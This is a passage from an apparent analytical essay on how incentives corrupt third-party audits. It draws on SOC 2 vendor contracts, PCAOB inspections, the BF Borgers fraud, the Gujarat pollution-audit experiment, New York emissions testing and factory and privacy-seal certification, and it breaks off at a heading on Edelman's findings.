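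In April the magazine turned to the contracts between auditors and platform vendors, including referral deals, bundled fees and vendors' deadlines. An auditor who gets most of its clients from one platform could lose them all by giving a few of them unfavorable opinions. Some contracts let the vendor change the auditor's fee on its own. If the vendor halves the fee, the auditor has to do less work or lose money. A fixed deadline has a similar effect, because the auditor may need more time when the evidence looks wrong.

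The Journal of Accountancy also describes some less obvious contract terms. Under a non-disparagement clause, an auditor agrees not to criticise the vendor. This may stop the auditor from telling the client, as required, that the platform has lost its link to the client's cloud account and its evidence is out of date. Some contracts make the auditor pay the vendor to see the evidence, which gives the auditor a reason to look at less of it. Others let the vendor sit in on the auditor's conversations with the client.

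An auditor with such a contract should judge how serious the threat is, add safeguards and, if these are not enough, turn down the work. This is sensible advice, but it relies on an auditor whose income depends on the contract to decide whether the contract is a problem. The next peer review, up to three and a half years later, may be the first time anyone else looks at that decision.

### The vendors' case

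The vendors' claim that they make SOC 2 more accessible is most plausible for companies new to it. Rubbinaccio says many of Secureframe's customers have never had a SOC 2 audit and are building their security routines from scratch. Without a cheap examination, such a company might not get one at all. The software can also show the company its security gaps before an auditor arrives.

The accountants concede much of this. Linton credits the tools with showing examiners how to use modern technology, and Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that many vendors and accounting firms use the software properly. Cohn (2026) reported in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* that Christina Ho, a former PCAOB member now at Oath Verified, thinks the AICPA should hear more from technology companies as auditing standards change.

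A software vendor that works with dozens of auditors sees far more of their work than a purchasing manager with a single report, so its referrals could steer customers away from bad auditors. Secureframe says that it does this and that customers remain free to choose their own auditor. But a vendor also benefits from auditors who finish quickly and rarely upset customers, and those may not be the careful ones, so its referrals are much harder to justify than its software.

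### Why one file is not enough

In a May alert, the AICPA warned its peer reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The AICPA says reviewers should ask how the firm uses outside platforms, whether its timelines are plausible and whether it fits its tests to each client. If the answers are worrying, they should pull several files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would probably lead the reviewer to call the work "nonconforming", which makes a bad rating more likely.

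This is aimed at the pattern in the leaked Delve drafts. How well five files work depends on how much the firm copies. Suppose that it copies its tests and results for 30% of its clients and does honest work for the rest. The reviewer needs at least two copied files to notice. With five files picked at random from a large number, the chance of that is

1 − 0.7^5 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7^4 ≈ 0.47.

Checking five files should catch a firm that copies for every client, since comparing any two would reveal the copying. If the firm copies only for its lowest-paying clients, five files will miss it about half the time, while ten will catch it about 85% of the time. A reviewer could do better by running a text search over all the firm's reports for the year, as DeepDelver did with the leaked files.

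From June 1, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms and help them choose files. Some reviews then receive "enhanced oversight", in which a specialist rereads one of the files and checks whether the peer reviewer reached the right conclusion. The AICPA considers enhanced oversight to have been effective since it began in the mid-2010s, but the Journal of Accountancy gives no figures. There appear to be no published results yet for the SOC 2 reviews that followed the alert.

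State boards can take away an accountant's licence. None appears to have publicly disciplined a firm over boilerplate SOC 2 reports between June and early December 2026, though cases may be under way in private.

In October, the AICPA proposed an update to the Trust Services Criteria, with comments due by January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November, it also proposed changes to the rules for describing a company's system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Better criteria may help an auditor who judges badly, but they will do little about one who never tests anything.

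### Arthur Andersen and the end of self-regulation

Auditors of US public companies once relied on peer review too. That ended after Enron, an energy trader that hid debts in partnerships outside its accounts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000, so Andersen could have lost both fees by giving an honest but unwelcome opinion. As investigators closed in, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents.

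A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had almost no business left.

Deloitte & Touche, another of the big five, had peer-reviewed Andersen, Enron's auditor, and given it a clean report, which Andersen made public in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Deloitte could expect one of its few large rivals to review it in turn, which gave it little reason to be harsh. But a reviewer who samples a huge firm can also easily miss one bad client, and one case cannot show that peer review never works.

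WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, collapsed in July 2002. That month, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. The money comes mainly from fees on listed companies and brokers, who cannot choose who inspects their auditors or withhold payment from an inspector they dislike.

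### What the inspectors find

Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with 100 or more public-company clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors read parts of selected audits, mostly ones that look risky. The most serious findings, published in Part I.A of the public report, concern audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, which is close to the definition of a hollow attestation.

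*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such findings at the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

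Smaller firms tend to do worse. In 2024, inspectors found problems in about half the audits they read at eight mid-sized firms, compared with 39% of all the audits they inspected that year (Bloomberg Law, *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams*, 2025). For audits of brokerage firms, the figure was 66% in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

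These rates do not mean that a third or a half of company accounts are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that the inspected audits are not a representative sample and that accounts can be correct even if the auditor failed to check them properly. PCAOB inspectors faulted 3 of 64 Deloitte audits, all three for how they tested revenue (PCAOB, 2026). Still, nobody has comparable figures for SOC 2, because most results are private and the public ones rate firms rather than individual examinations.

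### Whether inspection makes audits better

The best evidence on whether inspection improves audits comes from foreign auditors. A foreign company that lists its shares in the United States needs an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Lamoreaux found no noticeable difference between the two groups before inspections began, so inspection probably explains at least part of the gap.

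Jagan Krishnan, Jayanthi Krishnan and Hakjoon Song found something similar in *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality* (2017). After the PCAOB inspected foreign auditors, the auditors' clients recorded fewer unusual accruals. Accruals are amounts a company books before cash changes hands, and they are a common way to inflate profits.

These measures are all proxies for audit quality. For instance, an auditor who fears the inspectors may issue too many warnings. Countries that keep inspectors out may also differ from the rest in ways that happened to matter more after inspections started. But several measures moved in the expected direction. There is no comparable evidence for peer review of SOC 2 firms.

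### BF Borgers: inspectors found the problem and the firm kept growing

On May 3, 2024, the SEC (2024) charged BF Borgers, an audit firm in Lakewood, Colorado, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud that inspection had not stopped. It found that staff, on Borgers's instructions, had copied working papers from earlier audits of the same clients, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers regularly recorded planning meetings that had never taken place, in which auditors were supposed to discuss the client's business and where its accounts might go wrong. They also falsely showed that both Borgers and a second reviewer had approved the work.

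Between January 2021 and June 2023, the firm's 369 clients used its audits and reviews in their SEC filings. The work was substandard in more than 1,500 of those filings, at least 75% of the total. The SEC's enforcement director called it "one of the largest wholesale failures by gatekeepers in our financial markets". Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban from practising before the SEC.

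The ban also hurt the auditor's clients. Under the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), they had to find a new auditor, who generally also had to re-audit any earlier year that a new annual report had to include.

The PCAOB's inspectors had seen bad work at the firm five years before the ban.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Inspectors fault 8 of 9 audits; the firm has 80 public clients |
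| 2021 | Inspectors fault 10 of 10 audits; the firm has 168 public clients |
| 2022 | Inspectors fault 11 of 11 audits |
| December 22, 2022 | The PCAOB completes its report on the 2021 inspection |
| November 7, 2023 | The PCAOB completes another report, apparently on the 2022 inspection |
| May 3, 2024 | The SEC bans the firm |

According to the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022), the firm did nothing to test whether one client's customers owed the money recorded in its accounts. It completed a large part of another audit after issuing its audit report. For a third client, staff noted that some accounting entries lacked proper documents or any business purpose, but they did not consider whether this might point to fraud.

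One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year. If the partner worked 2,000 hours, that would leave less than 14 hours for each audit, even with no time spent finding clients or running the firm. Two people did the second review on about 96% of the audits, and inspectors doubted that either knew enough to do it. Reviewers signed off through one shared account with the initials "DA", which other staff could also use.

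The inspectors therefore needed only one or two files to see that something was badly wrong. If 75% of a firm's audits are bad, the chance that ten picked at random are all good is 0.25^10, or about one in a million. The inspectors may have taken longer to recognise fraud, because they see the auditor's papers and not the client's books. A missing test is obvious in those papers, but a copied one can look complete unless the inspector also has last year's papers or asks the staff whether the meeting took place.

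Clients and investors learned much less than the inspectors did. The PCAOB's report refers to the companies by letter, so a shareholder in "Issuer A" could not tell that the finding concerned their company. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB must also withhold criticism of a firm's quality control for 12 months and may publish it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. The withheld criticism included the figure of 147 audits for one partner, so the public could not read it until at least late December 2023. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* explains that any disciplinary case stays secret until it is over. The PCAOB may therefore have been pursuing the firm without anyone outside knowing.

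The inspection results that the PCAOB could publish did not drive clients away from BF Borgers. Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers* reports that the firm dominated the rankings for new SEC audit clients in 2021. Its later clients included Trump Media & Technology Group, which runs the social network Truth Social. Some clients may not have looked at the inspection record, and others may have wanted an auditor who asked few questions. A company that needs an auditor's signature to keep its listing has much the same motive as a start-up that needs a SOC 2 report to close a sale.

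Above all, a bad inspection had no automatic consequence. The PCAOB can fine a firm or cancel its registration, but it has to bring a case first, and BF Borgers could take on new clients in the meantime. If failing 8 of 9 inspected audits had barred the firm from taking new public clients until it passed an inspection, it would have stayed at about 80 clients instead of growing to 168 within two years. Peer review of SOC 2 firms has the same weakness, since a firm that fails can usually keep signing reports while it takes corrective courses.

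Penalties for individual partners have sometimes been light. The PCAOB fined a former BF Borgers partner $15,000 over audits in which her reports described procedures that nobody had fully carried out, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Ex-BF Borgers Partner’s Bad Auditing Judgment Results in $15,000 Fine*.

### An inspector under political pressure

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of a large budget bill, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff, according to George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million,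 according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

Against this background, Kramer doubts the latest results for the four largest firms. Their combined rate of serious findings fell from 20% to 8% in a year, whereas the earlier trend pointed to somewhere between 14% and 17%. If nothing had changed at EY, he calculates, random variation would produce a drop as large as EY's only about once in 6,000 tries. (The true odds are less extreme, since he chose the firm with the biggest drop and inspectors do not pick audits at random, but luck is still a poor explanation.)

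Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though he admits this is speculation. Firms can contest a draft report in private, and the four final reports have dates spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. All six firms in the table improved, including two that are much smaller and presumably have less political influence. That is consistent with real progress, but also with inspectors having become more lenient with everyone.

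Corrections to published accounts would be a better test of the 2025 audits than the inspection reports, which cannot settle the question because their own reliability is in doubt. If the audits really were better, fewer of those companies should have to restate their figures over the next few years.

The PCAOB's new plans could strengthen or weaken its oversight of auditors. In November, it approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 that still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It wants to find audit failures faster, and its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, speaks of going "back to the basics" of rigorous audits. It has also created five enforcement units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). One covers "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI,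 and another covers "non-affiliated" firms, presumably those like BF Borgers that belong to no global network. But the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, Cohn reported in August (2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

As part of its strategy, the board wants to direct enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This is especially worrying for hollow audits because an auditor can copy working papers for years before any client collapses, and until then there may be no loss to demonstrate.

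### Would inspectors help SOC 2?

Defenders of peer review can point out that SOC 2 auditors have to understand cloud systems, access rights and software development, and that other SOC 2 auditors know this work best. Few of them can be spared for reviews. A guide to peer review from the AICPA (2026) includes an entry for firms that have trouble finding a suitable reviewer for SOC work. A public inspectorate would have to hire from the same small pool, and probably pay more than government-style bodies like to.

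Peer review is also cheap. The PCAOB's $350 million budget, divided by the 150 or so inspection reports it publishes each year, is about $2.3 million per report. That overstates the cost of an inspection, because the budget also pays for standards and enforcement, and inspecting the largest audit firms takes far more work than inspecting any SOC 2 firm would. An inspectorate that visited Rubbinaccio's 261 firms every three years would make only 87 visits a year. But even a visit that cost a tenth of the PCAOB's average would be a heavy burden for a firm that sells examinations for a few thousand dollars each. Any proposal for a PCAOB for AI auditors also has to settle who would pay.

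Another objection is that inspection drives auditors out of business. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left the market between 2001 and 2008. Those that left generally had weaker peer review and inspection records, and their former clients were more likely to get a warning about possible bankruptcy from the next auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many rules at once, so inspection was not the only cause, but the study suggests that losing some auditors can raise average audit quality.

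SOC 2 would probably lose some of its cheapest firms in the same way, and prices would rise. Small suppliers that use honest but inexpensive auditors might no longer be able to afford a report. A cheaper first step would be to publish every SOC 2 firm's peer review rating and to review a firm sooner if its number of clients doubles. Neither measure would need a new inspectorate, but the BF Borgers case showed that publishing bad results does little if clients are happy to hire the firm anyway.

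## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: a randomised test of who pays

Hundreds of companies were free to choose their own auditor and chose BF Borgers, a bad one. Taking that choice away from clients is a more drastic remedy than publishing inspection results. The best evidence on whether this works comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For some plants, they changed who picked the auditor, who paid and who checked the work.

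They could also find out which audit reports were true, because anyone with the right equipment can measure the smoke from a factory chimney again. Studies of financial audits rely on proxies instead.

### How plants bought their audits

3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that farmers took the state government to court in 1995 for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court then ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

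The rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed no report.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, partly because the regulator did not follow up on them.

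### What the researchers changed

The sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them into the new system and left the other 240 in the old one as a control group. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups are probably due to the new rules.

| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
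| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated; about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Backchecks | None until the end of the second year | A random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year only |

A backcheck is a second, independent inspection of a case the auditor has already reported on. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges were not competing with the auditors for work, because the rules did not let them audit plants in this category.

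To set the bonus, the researchers averaged the gap between each auditor's readings and the backchecks across several pollutants. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500. The researchers had to average because a plant's pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch may not be the auditor's fault.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The results show how honestly auditors reported under the old system.

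### Too many readings just under the limit

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the backchecks found that only 41% were. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
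|---|---|---|
| Control plants | 73% | 19% |
| Treatment plants | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the backchecks did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply. Some plants were far cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a safe number costs less than measuring the real one. A buyer of these reports would therefore have learned about as much from them as from a Delve template.

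Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the control auditors' reports than in the backchecks. Some of this gap may reflect lower pollution on audit days rather than lying. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, while backchecks were unannounced. Advance notice can't easily explain the difference between the two groups of auditors, though, because those in the new system also announced their visits.

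Under the new system the gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. The table shows that treatment auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit.

### Plants polluted less, but mostly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Even a small fraction of a standard deviation could be a lot of pollution. For one common measure of water pollution, 0.13 standard deviations equalled 27 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere, close to the limit of 30.

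Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but air pollution fell by only 0.05, too small to distinguish from no change. J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, obscures this difference in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by crediting the reform with a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants". The overall fall depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were real because those plants had long records of violations.

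The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The worst polluters seem to have cut their pollution, which fits how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. Better audits may do much less where nobody acts on the results, as with the customers who filed a SOC 2 report without reading it.

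The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, though they describe both figures as tentative.

### The same auditors, two sets of rules

The new system seems to have changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants, slightly more than the 15-point difference for all auditors. If the difference had come from honest firms joining the new system, it should have disappeared in this comparison.

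This is good evidence that the firms' incentives mattered more than their character, and against the idea that auditors worked harder just because they had more money, since a richer firm could have done better work at all its plants. However, the comparison is between firms' reports, and a firm with several teams may have sent its most careful one to the plants where someone might check, though it would still be responding to incentives. Also, when the researchers compared the same firms' reports directly with backchecks, the result was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

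It is much harder to tell which part of the package caused the improvement. Every treatment plant got random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and backchecks together, because the sample was too small to test them separately. The bonus came a year later, and reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as it began. That suggests the bonus helped, but its timing was not randomised. Backchecks may also have had an effect on their own. Auditors reported more accurately at control plants too when the colleges had recently backchecked one of their plants, presumably because a check at the control plants now seemed possible.

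### When lying pays

A simple model shows why the parts may need each other. Suppose an auditor has found a violation and is deciding whether to hide it. Let F be the yearly fee, T the number of years the auditor hopes to keep the client, q the chance that an honest report loses the client, p the chance that someone catches a false report, and D the penalty if they do. Lying pays when

q × T × F > p × D.

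With a fee of $10,000, five years of expected work and a 50% risk of losing the client, honesty costs an auditor an expected 0.5 × 5 × $10,000 = $25,000. If the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million for lying to lose money on average. At 20%, the rate of backchecks in Gujarat, it has to exceed only $125,000. A small audit firm would go bankrupt long before it paid $2.5 million, so the threat of such a fine deters it no more than the threat of bankruptcy.

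The $25,000 figure is too high if the auditor can easily replace a lost client, and too low if other clients also leave because they hear that the auditor is strict.

Random assignment and central payment bring q close to zero, because the plant can no longer dismiss the auditor. That removes the reason to please the client but not the reason to be lazy. If c is the money saved by skipping the measurements, lying pays when

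q × T × F + c > p × D.

Suppose c is $4,000. Even with q at zero, the auditor gains by inventing a clean result unless the penalty exceeds $400,000 when the chance of detection is 1%, or $20,000 when it is 20%. So an auditor whom the client can't fire still needs checking. Backchecks alone aren't enough either, because a reputation for leniency would still win clients. Higher pay alone would probably do little, because auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

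The penalty need not be a fine. Imagine an auditor with 15 such clients, each worth $50,000 over five years, who would lose the licence, and with it all $750,000, after one failed backcheck. Honest reports to all 15 would cost the auditor about half the clients, or $375,000. If the auditor lies to all of them and the regulator checks 1% of cases, the chance of getting caught at least once is 1 − 0.99^15, or 14%, for an expected loss of about $105,000. Lying is much cheaper. If the regulator checks 20%, the chance is 96% and the expected loss about $724,000, so honesty is cheaper. (A real regulator would want more than one mismatch before taking away a licence, which lowers these odds somewhat.)

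The model fits BF Borgers too: p was high for the audits that inspectors selected, but for years D was close to zero.

### Gujarat adopted half of the package

The regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but changing the audit system required the High Court's consent, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, so neither the plant nor an official can choose the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. But the regulator did not keep the backchecks, and as of 2019, according to 3ie, officials were still reading audit reports at their desks instead of sending anyone to measure again. A former official said the regulator had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and postponed the rest. 3ie suspects the reason was a lack of staff and money, or the influence of existing auditors.

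In the model, Gujarat lowered q and left p small. That should help, because the auditor no longer has to please the plant, but an auditor can still save money by inventing readings. No published trial appears to have tested this reduced version, so the 80% fall in false reports may not hold for Gujarat's current system. The same caution applies to India's 2025 national audit rules, which also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

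Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but continued to let plants certify themselves. Neither state had an existing group of outside auditors to reform or a court order requiring audits.

While the audit trial was running, the same team doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and required that the extra visits be random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers estimate that an inspection targeted by officials cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

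This doesn't undermine backchecks. An inspector looking for polluters should go where pollution is likely, but a backcheck is meant to worry every auditor, so no auditor should be able to predict it. A regulator could reasonably do some of both. It could check all auditors at random at some minimum rate, then use the readings it already has on file to pick out auditors whose results cluster just under the limit and check them more often.

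Gujarat has also begun to rely less on visits. Plants across the state have installed devices that send the regulator live readings of their particulate emissions. In Surat, researchers randomly assigned half of 344 factories that were already adopting these monitors to a market for pollution permits. J-PAL reports that emissions from the factories in the market fell by 20% to 30% relative to the rest. Since both groups were adopting monitors, this is evidence that the market reduced emissions, not that the monitors did, although the market could hardly have worked without readings that people trusted.

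### Car owners who choose their inspector

New York State's car emissions testing shares one part of the Gujarat package, the fixed fee, but drivers still choose who tests their cars. Private garages do the tests at a price set by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage can't compete on price, but it can compete by letting cars pass, and it earns far more from a loyal customer's repairs than from the test.

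In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and checked whether cars passed more often at facilities with more rivals, after controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood and year.

Each extra rival raised the pass rate slightly, by about 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so one more rival turned roughly one in 80 failures into a pass. The first rival appears to have had about three times the average effect.

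More passes could have an honest cause, such as better repairs in busy areas. Several further results make that unlikely:

- Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not pass more cars when rivals were nearby. They have no customers to lose.
- Rivals raised the pass rate for cars from 2000 and earlier by about 0.25 points each, but had almost no effect on newer ones. The rules made it easier to cheat on the older cars, because a mechanic could erase the fault codes and still leave two of the car's self-checks incomplete. Newer cars could have only one.
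- New garages, which most needed customers, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

Drivers also punished strictness. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back to the same garage the next year.

The researchers had no backchecks, so they inferred cheating from patterns and could not identify any particular result as false. They also measured only the extra leniency that comes with a nearby rival, which leaves out any leniency common to all garages. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail pass fraudulently. The state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, at least one per facility, and revoked 66 licences.

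A fixed fee therefore does not stop an inspector from competing for clients who want a pass. The same could happen in a SOC 2 referral network with standard prices. Even so, Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, uses a theoretical model to show that a market of many small competing firms can resist misconduct if, for example, firms respond to new rivals by specialising.

### Factory auditors: who pays, who returns and who has training

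Big clothing and electronics brands pay auditing companies to check their suppliers for child labour, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and similar violations. Sometimes the brand makes the supplier pay instead. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, carried out by one of the world's largest such companies between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

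| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |

Teams with longer-serving members also reported more violations, but the gain from each extra year shrank and eventually disappeared. A graduate degree made no clear difference, so training in how to audit seems to matter more than general education. Unannounced audits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

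The 8% difference linked to payment is small compared with the gap between reported and true pollution in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands usually decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays for an audit it did not arrange has less power over the auditor than a plant that can hire a different auditor next year. If this explains the difference, letting a plant choose its auditor is a bigger problem than having it pay. But the two studies measure different things, so this is only a guess.

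The reports also count only the violations that auditors recorded, which may not be all those in the factory. Returning auditors may find fewer because they are too close to the managers or habitually look in the same places. The researchers controlled for the number of previous audits at a factory, since later audits tend to find fewer problems, but nobody rechecked the factories for missed violations. Brands also did not decide at random who paid. The auditing company told the researchers that it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, which makes the results for training and returning auditors somewhat more trustworthy than the result for payment.

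### Checking work that no instrument can measure

Some security controls are nearly as easy to recheck as smokestack emissions. For example, a second auditor can repeat the check that former employees no longer have access, even ten days later if the system keeps a reliable log.

Judgments are much harder to backcheck, such as whether one day is soon enough to close an administrator's account, or whether an AI model is safe to release. Two careful auditors can disagree, and an auditor who lied can claim to have simply reached a different view. In the model, p therefore falls even if the number of second inspections stays the same. The accuracy bonus could even speed up checklist drift. If auditors earn more for agreeing with a second auditor, and there is no true reading to agree on, both have reason to stick to the standard list and report what the other is likely to report.

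A second auditor can still find out whether the first one did the work, for instance by asking staff whether an interview took place. But the second auditor is less likely to notice that a test had little to do with the risk.

Random assignment and central payment need no instrument, but they have a drawback where auditors have to learn a complicated business. A pollution auditor fills in the same form at each plant and can start with a new one every year, but a financial auditor may need months to understand a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. That would make better use of what the auditor has learned, but it would also give the auditor and the managers more time to become friendly, and returning auditors appeared to report less in the factory audits.

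## Website trust marks: privacy seals and encryption certificates

A privacy seal is a small badge showing visitors that an outside organisation has approved how a website handles personal data. Gujarat's most polluting plants had to submit an audit, but websites choose whether to buy a seal, so the sites that apply may be worse than those that don't. According to *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), TRUSTe, the best-known seller, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on its members' own accounts of their practices.

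Websites also use encryption certificates, which browsers check to confirm that they have reached the site named in the address bar. The companies that issue these certificates have had worse failures than TRUSTe, but a few browser makers can put a bad issuer out of business, and public logs now help them find one.

### Who buys a seal

Adverse selection occurs when an offer mostly attracts the people the other side least wants to deal with. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 online shops are honest and the other 100 send spam or install unwanted software. An honest shop with regular customers gains little from a seal, so only 10% of honest shops buy one. A dishonest shop depends on strangers, who may find a seal reassuring, so 30% of dishonest shops buy one.

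| | Honest | Dishonest | Share dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shops | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Shops with a seal, if the seller accepts everyone | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| Shops without a seal, if the seller accepts everyone | 810 | 70 | 8% |
| Shops with a seal, if the seller rejects 90% of dishonest applicants | 90 | 3 | 3% |

If the company selling the seal accepts every applicant, visitors should trust a shop less when they see the seal. The seal becomes useful once the company rejects more than two-thirds of dishonest applicants, because fewer than 10% of dishonest shops then have it. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to derive the same condition, that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones do.

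### What Edelman found

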